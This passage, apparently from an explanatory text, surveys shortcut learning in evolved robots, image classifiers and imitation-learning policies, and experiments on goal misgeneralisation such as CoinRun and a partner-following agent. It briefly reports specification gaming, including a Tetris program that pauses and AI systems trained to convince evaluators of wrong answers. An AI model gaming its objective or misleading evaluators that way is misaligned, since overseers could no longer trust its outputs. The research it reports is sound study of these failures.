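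This rule would be useless in a square arena, where all the walls are the same length. A square arena would therefore have been a good test of whether the robots relied on wall length, but Floreano and Urzelai mention no such test in their summary of the experiment.

Miglino and Lund wanted to examine an explanation of animal behaviour, not build a robot that could find its way anywhere, so using the walls was not a fault. Like Pfungst's tests of Clever Hans, their result counts against inferring complex reasoning from good performance. But Pfungst changed the horse's cue directly, whereas the robots only show that a simpler mechanism could produce the rats' results. Floreano and Urzelai stress that it would be wrong to conclude that rats use the same mechanism.

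### Signals from rival robots

Unlike a lamp or a wall, other robots can evolve to exploit a robot's behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which Sara Mitri and colleagues rewarded groups of small robots for finding food and avoiding poison. Large red lights represented both, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot also had a blue light that the others could see.

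The blue light could therefore save a robot from inspecting every red one. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a review of research on robot communication, reports that groups with visual communication performed significantly better in this kind of task. In some of Mitri's experiments, robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food. Competing robots then evolved to show blue at the poison.

Suppose a robot gains one point for reaching food and loses one for reaching poison. Approaching blue lights gains points on average as long as more than half of them are at food. Once most of them are at poison, the same rule loses points, although neither the food nor the poison has changed. Lehman and colleagues report that the signal became misleading but give no figures for how much this hurt the deceived robots' performance.

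How reliable the signal is depends on which other robots are present. Floreano and Keller (2010) report in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* that robots readily evolved to reveal the position of food to genetically related robots, even though this increased competition for the food. Unrelated robots never did so when selection acted on individuals.

Floreano and Keller also describe a contest between predator and prey robots that involved the same weakness in infrared sensing as the wall-colour experiment. The prey could move twice as fast as the predators but detected them only with infrared sensors. In one simulated run, the prey evolved to race along the white walls of the arena. The predators then evolved to back against a wall and wait. Their bodies reflected less infrared light than the walls did, so the prey detected them too late.

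Selection among the predators thus had the same effect as repainting the walls. The prey later evolved to spin in place instead of racing, which made it harder for a predator to approach from a side without sensors.

The predators in this run also depended on their training conditions. At one stage they caught the prey so quickly that they almost never had time to hit a wall. Selection for avoiding walls weakened, and they lost the ability.

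### Telling balls from walls with poor sensors

Poor sensors do not always lead to a shortcut. In another experiment that Floreano and Urzelai describe, a Khepera with a gripper had to find and pick up as many table-tennis balls as possible in an arena. Its front infrared sensors had too little resolution to distinguish a ball from a wall.

The best robots solved this by moving. They drove backwards until they detected something, then turned on the spot until they faced it. As a robot turned, the object passed across several neighbouring sensors, and their combined readings were enough to tell a ball from a wall. The robot picked up the object if it was a ball and otherwise kept driving backwards.

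The turn helped because it gave the controller information that a single reading lacked. A ball is narrow and a wall is wide, so they probably produced different patterns across the sensors. Width is also a better cue than brightness, since a wall is wide whatever its colour.

Floreano and Urzelai do not say whether the ball-collecting robots still succeeded with darker walls or balls of another size. They note that the robots' simple way of avoiding walls led them to explore the whole arena because of its shape. In an arena with a different layout, the robots might still have recognised the balls but found fewer of them.

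### Why roboticists want evolution to exploit regularities

Many roboticists see the use of such regularities as a main reason to evolve controllers. Floreano and Urzelai call them invariants, meaning relationships that stay constant. For example, people can see an object as having a constant size because its image on the retina shrinks with distance in a regular way. Floreano and Urzelai argue that evolved robots often find invariants that their designers could hardly have programmed, because these exist mainly in relation to the robot's own sensors and movements.

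Husbands and colleagues make a related case against designing complex controllers by hand. When people design complicated machines, they divide them into parts with few, well-defined interactions. Husbands and colleagues suspect that useful robot controllers need many interactions between their parts, and they see no evidence that people can design such systems by traditional analysis. Evolution requires no assumptions about how the controller should work, as long as the fitness function measures the desired behaviour. Their case rests on the difficulty of design, and their triangle experiment did not compare the evolved controller with a hand-designed one.

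Thompson applies the same reasoning to electronics. Engineers restrict how components interact so they can understand the circuit, but evolution can work without these restrictions and use physical effects that engineers would exclude. Thompson thinks the evolved circuit took up much less of the chip than a human design would have, but concedes that a brilliant designer might prove this wrong.

The same freedom lets circuits adapt too closely to the conditions in which they evolved, which Thompson calls the outstanding problem with the approach. Floreano and Keller likewise call reliance on peculiar features of the environment a major issue in evolutionary robotics, because fitness can fall sharply where those features are missing.

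Whether a regularity is useful or risky depends largely on whether it will persist when the robot is deployed. Floreano and Keller give an example of one that should persist, the slow update rate of a robot's sensors. They evolved a robot to move through a maze without collisions, and the best controllers drove at about half the maximum speed. Another 100 generations made them no faster. When the researchers increased the speed artificially, the robots often crashed, because their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds and detected walls too late.

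These controllers had adapted to the robot's own sensors, which stay the same in any maze. The daylight in Harvey's laboratory, by contrast, disappeared at night, even in the same room.

Some cases are harder to classify as shortcuts. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated organisms that earned points by following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism avoided the penalty by counting its steps and stopping after a fixed number. Lehman and colleagues present this as an elegant and legitimate solution, which it was for that trail. On a longer trail, the organism would stop too early, so its counter would be a shortcut if the researchers wanted it to follow trails of any length.

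An unusual solution can still be robust. Watson and Ficici's robots approached a light by spinning, and this worked despite differences in hardware better than the expected design did.

### How often does this happen?

These cases establish that artificial evolution can produce shortcuts in robots, simulated agents and electronic circuits, but they can't be used to estimate what share of evolved controllers rely on them. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes through mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers had little reason to submit a controller that worked for the intended reason, so the collection contains far more surprises than a random sample of experiments would.

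Published papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually report the final, successful version of an experiment and leave out the failures that led to it. Surprising behaviour is often a nuisance with little relevance to the research question, and many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report. The food-and-poison shortcut, for instance, reached a wide audience through the collection of anecdotes.

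To estimate how often shortcuts occur, researchers would need to run the same experiment many times independently and apply the same test to every resulting controller, including those that behaved as expected. Urzelai and Floreano's wall-colour experiment comes closest, with ten runs for each kind of network, but it covers only one task.

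## Why does training favour shortcuts?

Some shortcuts, such as heading for the lamp in the invented example, are the best rule available in training. But the training score alone does not explain why learners adopt other shortcuts, which score no better than the intended rule. Some of these rely on a cue that predicts success less well than one the learner neglected.

### Rules that earn the same score

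In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) discuss a thought experiment in which a neural network learns from a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move on every board. The network can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and both rules give zero error on the games in the book. Only a network that has learned chess can choose good moves on a board without an arrow.

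The training data here underdetermine the rule, meaning they fit several rules equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why models with equally good results on held-out data can behave differently in deployment. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two rules would fit a second book with arrows equally well.

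Rules can also tie even when the training setting contains situations that separate them. Suppose two cues disagree in 2% of situations, and an evolutionary algorithm scores each controller in ten situations drawn at random. About 82% of the controllers (0.98¹⁰) are scored only in situations where the cues agree, so their scores cannot depend on which cue they follow.

Underdetermination explains how a shortcut can survive training, but a tie favours neither rule. Something else has to tip the balance.

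### What search finds first

In Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's light-seeking robots, evolution favoured the solution that was easiest to find by chance. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the strengths of the connections between them. Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* had already described a neat solution, in which each sensor is connected to the wheel on the opposite side. A light on the left then speeds up the right wheel, and the robot turns towards the light.

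Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would find this design. Some of their robots backed towards the light instead, and others reached it by spinning in lopsided loops. Lehman and colleagues report that this happened because an extremely large part of the genetic space, the set of all possible connection strengths, produces spinning. Braitenberg's design occupies only a tiny part, because it requires a delicate balance to keep the robot switching between slight clockwise and slight anticlockwise turns.

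Lehman and colleagues give no figures, but a made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. If one random controller in 20 spins towards the light and one in 10,000 steers as Braitenberg described, a starting population of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one spinner and a 1% chance of containing at least one Braitenberg controller. Selection can start improving spinners in the first generation. Mutation also improves them easily, since a robot that curves slightly more or less tightly still works.

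Spinning kept working at motor speeds where Braitenberg's design failed, and spinners got stuck in corners less often, so spinning was not a shortcut in the sense used here. Evolutionary search is likely to find a solution that fills much of the genetic space, whether or not that solution is robust.

Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by changing its weights in small steps that reduce the error, has a similar bias towards solutions close to its starting point. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which networks could use either of two equally predictive image features. They typically favoured the one that a linear rule could more easily read from the untrained network.

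### Predictivity against availability

A feature's predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Earlier studies had mostly varied predictivity, so Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set each property independently.

Every example belonged to one of two classes and contained two hidden numbers, one for a core feature and one for a shortcut. A feature's predictivity was the probability that the sign of its number matched the class. The core feature's predictivity was always 90%, while the shortcut's ranged from just above 50% to 90%. The researchers made a feature more available by multiplying its number by an amplification factor before mixing both features into 100 input values. Multiplying the shortcut's number by 64 didn't change its sign,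 so the shortcut became easier to detect but no more predictive.

The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier might rely partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated the ideal classifier's reliance on it and subtracted this from the trained network's reliance. They measured both on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the features, so that the features conflicted in many of them. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the network relied on the shortcut as much as the ideal classifier did.

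When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was the worse predictor. One network examined in detail had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones trained on the same data. Bias was also greater when the core feature was hidden under extra layers of nonlinear processing. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias.

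Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two properties trade off in a wide two-layer network of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type. Let a be a feature's amplification, and let μ be the average of its hidden number in the positive class, in units of its standard deviation. A larger μ means higher predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

a × μ

If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% (μ = 1.28) and the shortcut 85% (μ = 1.04), the shortcut dominates once its amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times the core feature's. A shortcut with only 60% predictivity (μ = 0.25) would need about five times the core feature's amplification.

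The derivation establishes the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size, because it uses several approximations and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative. These ratios are therefore not thresholds for real networks.

In images, enlarging a feature can have the same effect as amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square in which each shape's colour indicated the class. The classifier relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was the worse predictor. Another ResNet-18, trained on photographs of birds, relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Its accuracy on birds against misleading backgrounds improved when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

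Tong and colleagues apply this account to robots. If a background texture always accompanies an object in the demonstrations, a policy may learn the texture more easily than the object's shape and position. The account also fits the Khepera robot among the white walls. Its network received infrared readings directly but would have had to infer a wall's true distance from the relation between successive readings.

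Later work has linked the two properties. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut agreed more often with the correct label. An experimenter can set amplification and predictivity separately, but how readily a network picks up a cue depends partly on how well the cue predicts the label. When data contain two shortcuts, the availability measure can also miss the one that the network learns later.

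### How an easy cue stops a network from learning another

Gradient starvation is one reason why a network that learns an easy cue first often doesn't learn a harder one afterwards. Once the network gets an example right using one feature, the example produces almost no error, so it does little to help the network learn any other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed it into a broader theory.

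A small invented example shows the arithmetic. An agent must turn left or right and has two cues. The easy cue has the value +3 when right is correct and −3 when left is correct. The hard cue has the values +1 and −1. Both cues are correct in every training case. The agent uses a logistic model:

probability of turning right = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Here x₁ is the easy cue, x₂ is the hard cue, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and σ converts the sum to a probability. Both weights start at 0. The error is 1 minus the probability of the correct turn, and each update raises each weight by the error times the size of its cue.

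At first the model gives each turn a probability of 50%, so the error is 0.5. The first update raises w₁ to 1.5 and w₂ to 0.5. When right is correct, the sum is now 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, which gives a probability of 99.3%. The error drops to 0.007, so the next update adds only 0.007 to the hard cue's weight. Without the easy cue, the same update would have added 0.38.

| Updates | Hard cue's weight, trained with the easy cue | Hard cue's weight, trained alone |
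|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 2.26 |

The hard cue is perfectly reliable in both columns. But if the easy cue disappears after ten updates, the model trained on both cues gives the correct turn a probability of 63%, compared with 91% for the model trained on the hard cue alone. If the easy cue points the wrong way instead, the first model's probability falls to about 1%.

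This model is linear, yet Hermann and colleagues found linear networks nearly unbiased. The results probably differ because the easy cue here is never wrong. In their data the shortcut was wrong at least 10% of the time, and a linear network could keep learning the right balance from its errors on those examples.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect in a network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. When the researchers shifted the groups slightly to open a narrow gap between them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training did not change this, and neither did several standard methods of preventing overfitting.

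They also proved a version of the result for a simplified network with two features, trained with cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in classification. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability, so the proof does not show which of the two causes the reduction.

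In a more realistic experiment, a network had to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digits were red or green, and the colour matched the correct class in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% in its test, so the shapes alone held enough information to do much better.

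When Pezeshki and colleagues changed the loss function to weaken the competition between features, the test score on coloured digits rose to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, but it also learned shape. This supports starvation as the cause, although they used the test data to tune every method they compared, which probably inflated the score.

### Traces of past actions

The mechanisms described so far apply to image classifiers as much as to robots. Agents have an additional problem, because their observations can contain traces of what they or their demonstrators have just done.

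de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car that learns to drive by imitating a person. The camera sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings almost perfectly, but the light is an effect of braking, and on the road the policy has no reason to start braking when a pedestrian steps out. A policy with the dashboard masked has to use the view of the road, and it drives well.

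Training can favour past actions as a cue because people rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. Suppose a driver alternates between braking and accelerating, switching every five seconds, and a recorder stores ten readings a second. The rule "repeat the previous action" would match the driver in 49 out of 50 readings, but it could never start braking.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in simple control tasks and Atari games. They gave two identical networks the same demonstrations but also gave one the demonstrator's previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the game screen. Both predicted the demonstrator's actions on held-out recordings with almost no error. When the networks acted on their own, the one that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, it predicted held-out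 actions better than the other network but played worse.

In a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than a policy without this history. But it drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the study's distance measure) and had nearly twice as many collisions. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. It can occur without an explicit cue such as a brake light, since a few recent observations are enough to reveal the last action.

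Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. A confounder, in the strict sense, is an unobserved influence on both the cue and the action. Spencer and colleagues found none in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, because the policy could observe every relevant variable. Plain imitation would learn the right rule if it had unlimited recordings of every kind of situation and a network able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour. They blame the failures on limited data or an inadequate network, combined with feedback. If a policy brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, so it brakes again.

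Small errors can compound when an agent's actions affect the situations it faces next. Suppose an agent trained to imitate a demonstrator performs a task with T steps, and at each step it makes a mistake with probability ε as long as it stays in situations the demonstrator visited. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. But one mistake can lead the agent into unfamiliar situations where it makes a mistake at every remaining step, so the worst-case expected total grows as T²ε. For 100 steps and an error probability of 0.001, that is on the order of 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

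Spencer and colleagues also found that plain imitation did very well on the standard benchmarks of the time, and concluded that these were too easy to reveal the problem. They correct the earlier explanation of the problem more than the observation that it occurs. In both explanations, the policy relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the demonstrator's actions well but becomes misleading once the policy's own actions produce it.

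In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this family of failures a persistent hazard of imitation learning and report a new example. They added a small correction network to π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy. Whenever a person took over the robot, the network learned the difference between the person's action and the one π0.5 had proposed.

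Giving the correction network the proposed action as an input made the robot worse at placing a thermal pad in simulation. π0.5 succeeded in 57.5% of attempts on its own and in 40.0% with this network. When the network received only the size of the proposed movement, the success rate rose to 95.0%.

Guo and colleagues prove why the extra input is dangerous. The correction is the person's action minus the proposed action, so a network that sees the proposed action can cancel it exactly. It must then learn the person's whole action from scratch, which a small network with few examples does badly. They call this causal confusion, but the problem here is that the network can discard the larger policy's knowledge, not that a cue becomes false after training, as with the brake light. With the extra input, fewer attempts succeeded than with π0.5 alone, but the pad covered more of its target area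 on average (50.9% against 39.3% on a measure of overlap).

### Success narrows what an agent sees

An agent's behaviour also determines which situations it can learn from. Skilled demonstrators seldom make mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. Spencer and colleagues note that if a demonstrator never visits some states, an imitator that strays into them may have no way to learn how to get back.

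Learning by trial and error has a similar weakness. Suppose a building has two doorways with red frames, one leading to a charging room and the other to a storeroom. A robot that wanders at random meets both equally often, so the rule "enter the red doorway" succeeds half the time. Once the robot has learned a route that passes only the charging room, the same rule succeeds every time, even though the building hasn't changed. Further training on that route cannot reveal the flaw in the rule, but if the robot starts from the other end of the corridor, it will drive into the storeroom.

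How well a cue predicts an outcome therefore depends partly on the agent's own behaviour, whereas in a fixed set of images it stays the same. The predator robots that lost the ability to avoid walls had narrowed their own experience in much the same way.

### Natural selection and evolutionary traps

Biologists see the same fault in animals. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defines an evolutionary trap as a break between the cues an animal uses to make a decision and the outcomes that normally follow that decision. The animal keeps responding to a cue that once led to food, a mate or a safe place to breed, even though a change in its environment has made the cue misleading.

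In a well-known case, Gwynne and Rentz (1983, *Beetles on the Bottle*) observed males of an Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, trying to mate with beer bottles. According to *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), an article from the American radio station KUNC, the researchers then placed four bottles on open ground. Two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it.

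Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and the light reflected by its small bumps. *How urbanization affects sexual communication*, a review, adds that the bottles may be a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural cue, because their sheen resembles the wing cases of large females. If so, the bottle is like the amplified feature in Hermann's experiments. This explanation remains a suggestion, because testing it would require bottles that differ only in colour or only in texture.

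Before there were bottles, a male that approached anything with the right colour and sheen would have found females about as well as a male with a more discriminating rule, so natural selection did not favour the more discriminating male. Similarly, selection among the Khepera's controllers did not favour those that could handle dark walls.

*The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, a study of midges, describes aquatic insects that lay their eggs on roads and buildings because these reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do, and the eggs die. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) explain that in such severe traps, animals can prefer the behaviour with the lowest fitness because it now comes with the cue that used to mark the highest.

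A trapped population continues to evolve, unlike a controller whose weights stay fixed after training. Animals that ignore the false cue leave more offspring, so the population may escape the trap. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that it can also shrink below the size it needs to survive before it adapts.

### When simple rules are the right rules

Training's preference for easy cues and simple rules is also a leading explanation of why neural networks generalise at all, so engineers may not want to remove it. A large network often has far more adjustable weights than training examples and can even fit random labels perfectly. Many of the functions that fit its training data would therefore be useless on new examples. Pezeshki and colleagues explain that researchers widely believe gradient descent avoids most of these functions because it tends towards simpler ones.

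Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation can help when new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The dominant features remain reliable in that case, and ignoring the weaker ones may protect the network from overfitting. A learner with no preference among rules would be no safer, because a set of examples doesn't determine what to do in situations outside it.

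A preference for simple rules leads a network to the intended rule when no simpler rule also works throughout training. A network learning from a chess book without arrows has to use the positions of the pieces to predict the best moves. If the book prints an arrow for each best move, following the arrows also works on every page and is simpler than learning chess. The network then learns to follow the arrows because of the same preference for simplicity that helped it learn from the plain book.

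A shortcut can raise average accuracy while failing on a small group within the same dataset. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond and dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images, so gender was a useful cue to hair colour. The network classified 94.6% of test images correctly overall, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, its worst group. Training with a modified loss function raised accuracy for the worst group to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. The shortcut therefore gave better average accuracy as long as the proportions of the groups stayed the same.

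Simplicity also depends on the learner. People find it easier to describe a robot that steers towards a light than one that spins towards it in lopsided loops, but Watson and Ficici's evolutionary search found the loops far more easily. The image classifier found a large coloured circle easier to use than a small coloured square, although both rules are equally short when written in words. A designer who judges a rule's simplicity by how easily a person can state it may therefore fail to predict which rule training will produce.

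## When is a shortcut a wrong goal, and when a lost skill?

The Khepera robot that got stuck against dark walls had a capability failure, because it could no longer get anywhere. The invented lamp-following robot shows goal misgeneralisation, because it still steers competently around the furniture but heads for a lamp with no dock beside it.

The same agent can lose its skill under one change and pursue a wrong goal under another. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D landscape in the correct order, which changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner, a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow this partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside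 down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner around the obstacles, was penalised repeatedly and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, along with a formal definition. The definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. Either τ comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, or it comes from a "device", a policy that maps observations to actions without pursuing anything. Averaging over many possible goals gives the probability p_agt(τ), and averaging over many possible devices gives p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the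 intended reward after the shift and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Langosco and colleagues tested this calculation on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path leading efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They chose these cases to be easy. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide which goals to include and how likely each one is.

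Shah and colleagues offer a looser definition that applies to any learning system. They call a model capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already performs well on that goal without further tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is still capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal, and they even apply it to an image classifier that detected rulers when it should have detected skin cancer.

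Some agents meet one definition but not the other. Suppose the lamp-following robot had a light sensor but no camera. It would still drive efficiently to stray lamps, so it would meet Langosco's definition. But quick tuning could not teach it to recognise docks, so Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires the agent to stay capable after the shift. The paper uses "goal-environment ambiguity" for the condition that makes the failure possible, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

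Misgeneralisation can also be partial. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour was between the intended goal and "always prefer shields".

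### How specification gaming differs

One way to tell goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming is to score the new behaviour with the original reward function. The Tetris program that learned to pause still does well on its flawed objective, so it is an example of specification gaming. The sphere-visiting agent lost points under the reward function that trained it, which indicates goal misgeneralisation.

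The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its example of a flawed signal is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

The distinction is harder to apply when the training signal comes from many people's judgements. InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its tuning included few harmful questions. If so, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. However, InstructGPT's raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. One of its developers guessed that the ratings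 of such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues do not settle the case.

### CoinRun and its companion experiments

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple video games with automatically generated levels. Each agent typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

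The researchers then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. They also made the coin invisible to estimate how often an agent that ignored it would miss it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than this, so the coin had some influence on them.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds, the numbers that set a training run's random choices. Their standard agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it seems to have hit the coin only by accident. When they spread the training coins over the last fifth of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

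Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. They trained one agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Even when the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agent relied on location unless that region was quite large. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed in random positions. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked its way.

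In the keys-and-chests game, the cue was the keys, which the agent needed for the intended goal of opening chests. Only opening chests earned reward, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it lost a skill as well as the intended goal, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

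The CoinRun agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's predictions to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. In a further test, Langosco and colleagues compared these predictions for 950 images with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference.

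They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor following the critic's predictions would have stopped there or come back, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases. The critic had come to associate reward with the wall rather than the coin, and the actor had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin.

### What later experiments changed

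In the maze experiment, the agent's apparent preference for the gem over the line may partly have been a failure to detect the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it. This made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

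The researchers built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. In the first 100 runs, most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

The explanation is that the agent receives colour as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and nothing in training determines which. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that agents relying on the green channel tended to prefer the green line, while those relying on the red channel tended to prefer the yellow gem. The agents differed only in their random seed. "Prefers colour to shape" was a reasonable description of one agent's choices, but it did not identify which colour channel the agent relied on.

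Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how many training levels must separate the proxy from the true goal. They call these distinguishing levels, and α is their share of the training set. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average, because it can go wrong only in the distinguishing levels. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best possible average, it can therefore stop at the proxy whenever

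α ≤ ε

For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02, pursuing the proxy is good enough. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, but it did occur in their experiments with standard training. A mouse trained on levels where the cheese was usually in a corner kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The share needed was about the same in their version of keys and chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be treated as a general rule.

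Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents have consistent preferences among objects they never had to choose between in training. They trained each of 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, or to reach one such object and then another. They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

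Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns the difference into a probability. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The agent should then choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit no set of scores. When Brown and Young fitted the scores on some pairs, they correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the others.

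These agents usually preferred shape to colour, the reverse of the original maze result. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, but the large number of agents partly makes up for this.

Some failures don't fit neatly into either category. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that contained two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled "A" and refused those labelled "B", and Bob did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. At first the model followed each policy about equally often.

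The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. If Alice has weight w and earns an average reward r on these questions, while Bob earns nothing by refusing, the model's average reward is wr. The quickest way to raise this average is to raise w, and the model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Training on B questions had the reverse effect.

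The model could still answer the B questions, since it answered the same ones under the other label. Training had changed which of two existing policies it used. Calling its refusals a lost skill would be misleading, but refusing is hardly the competent pursuit of another goal either.

### From shortcut to danger

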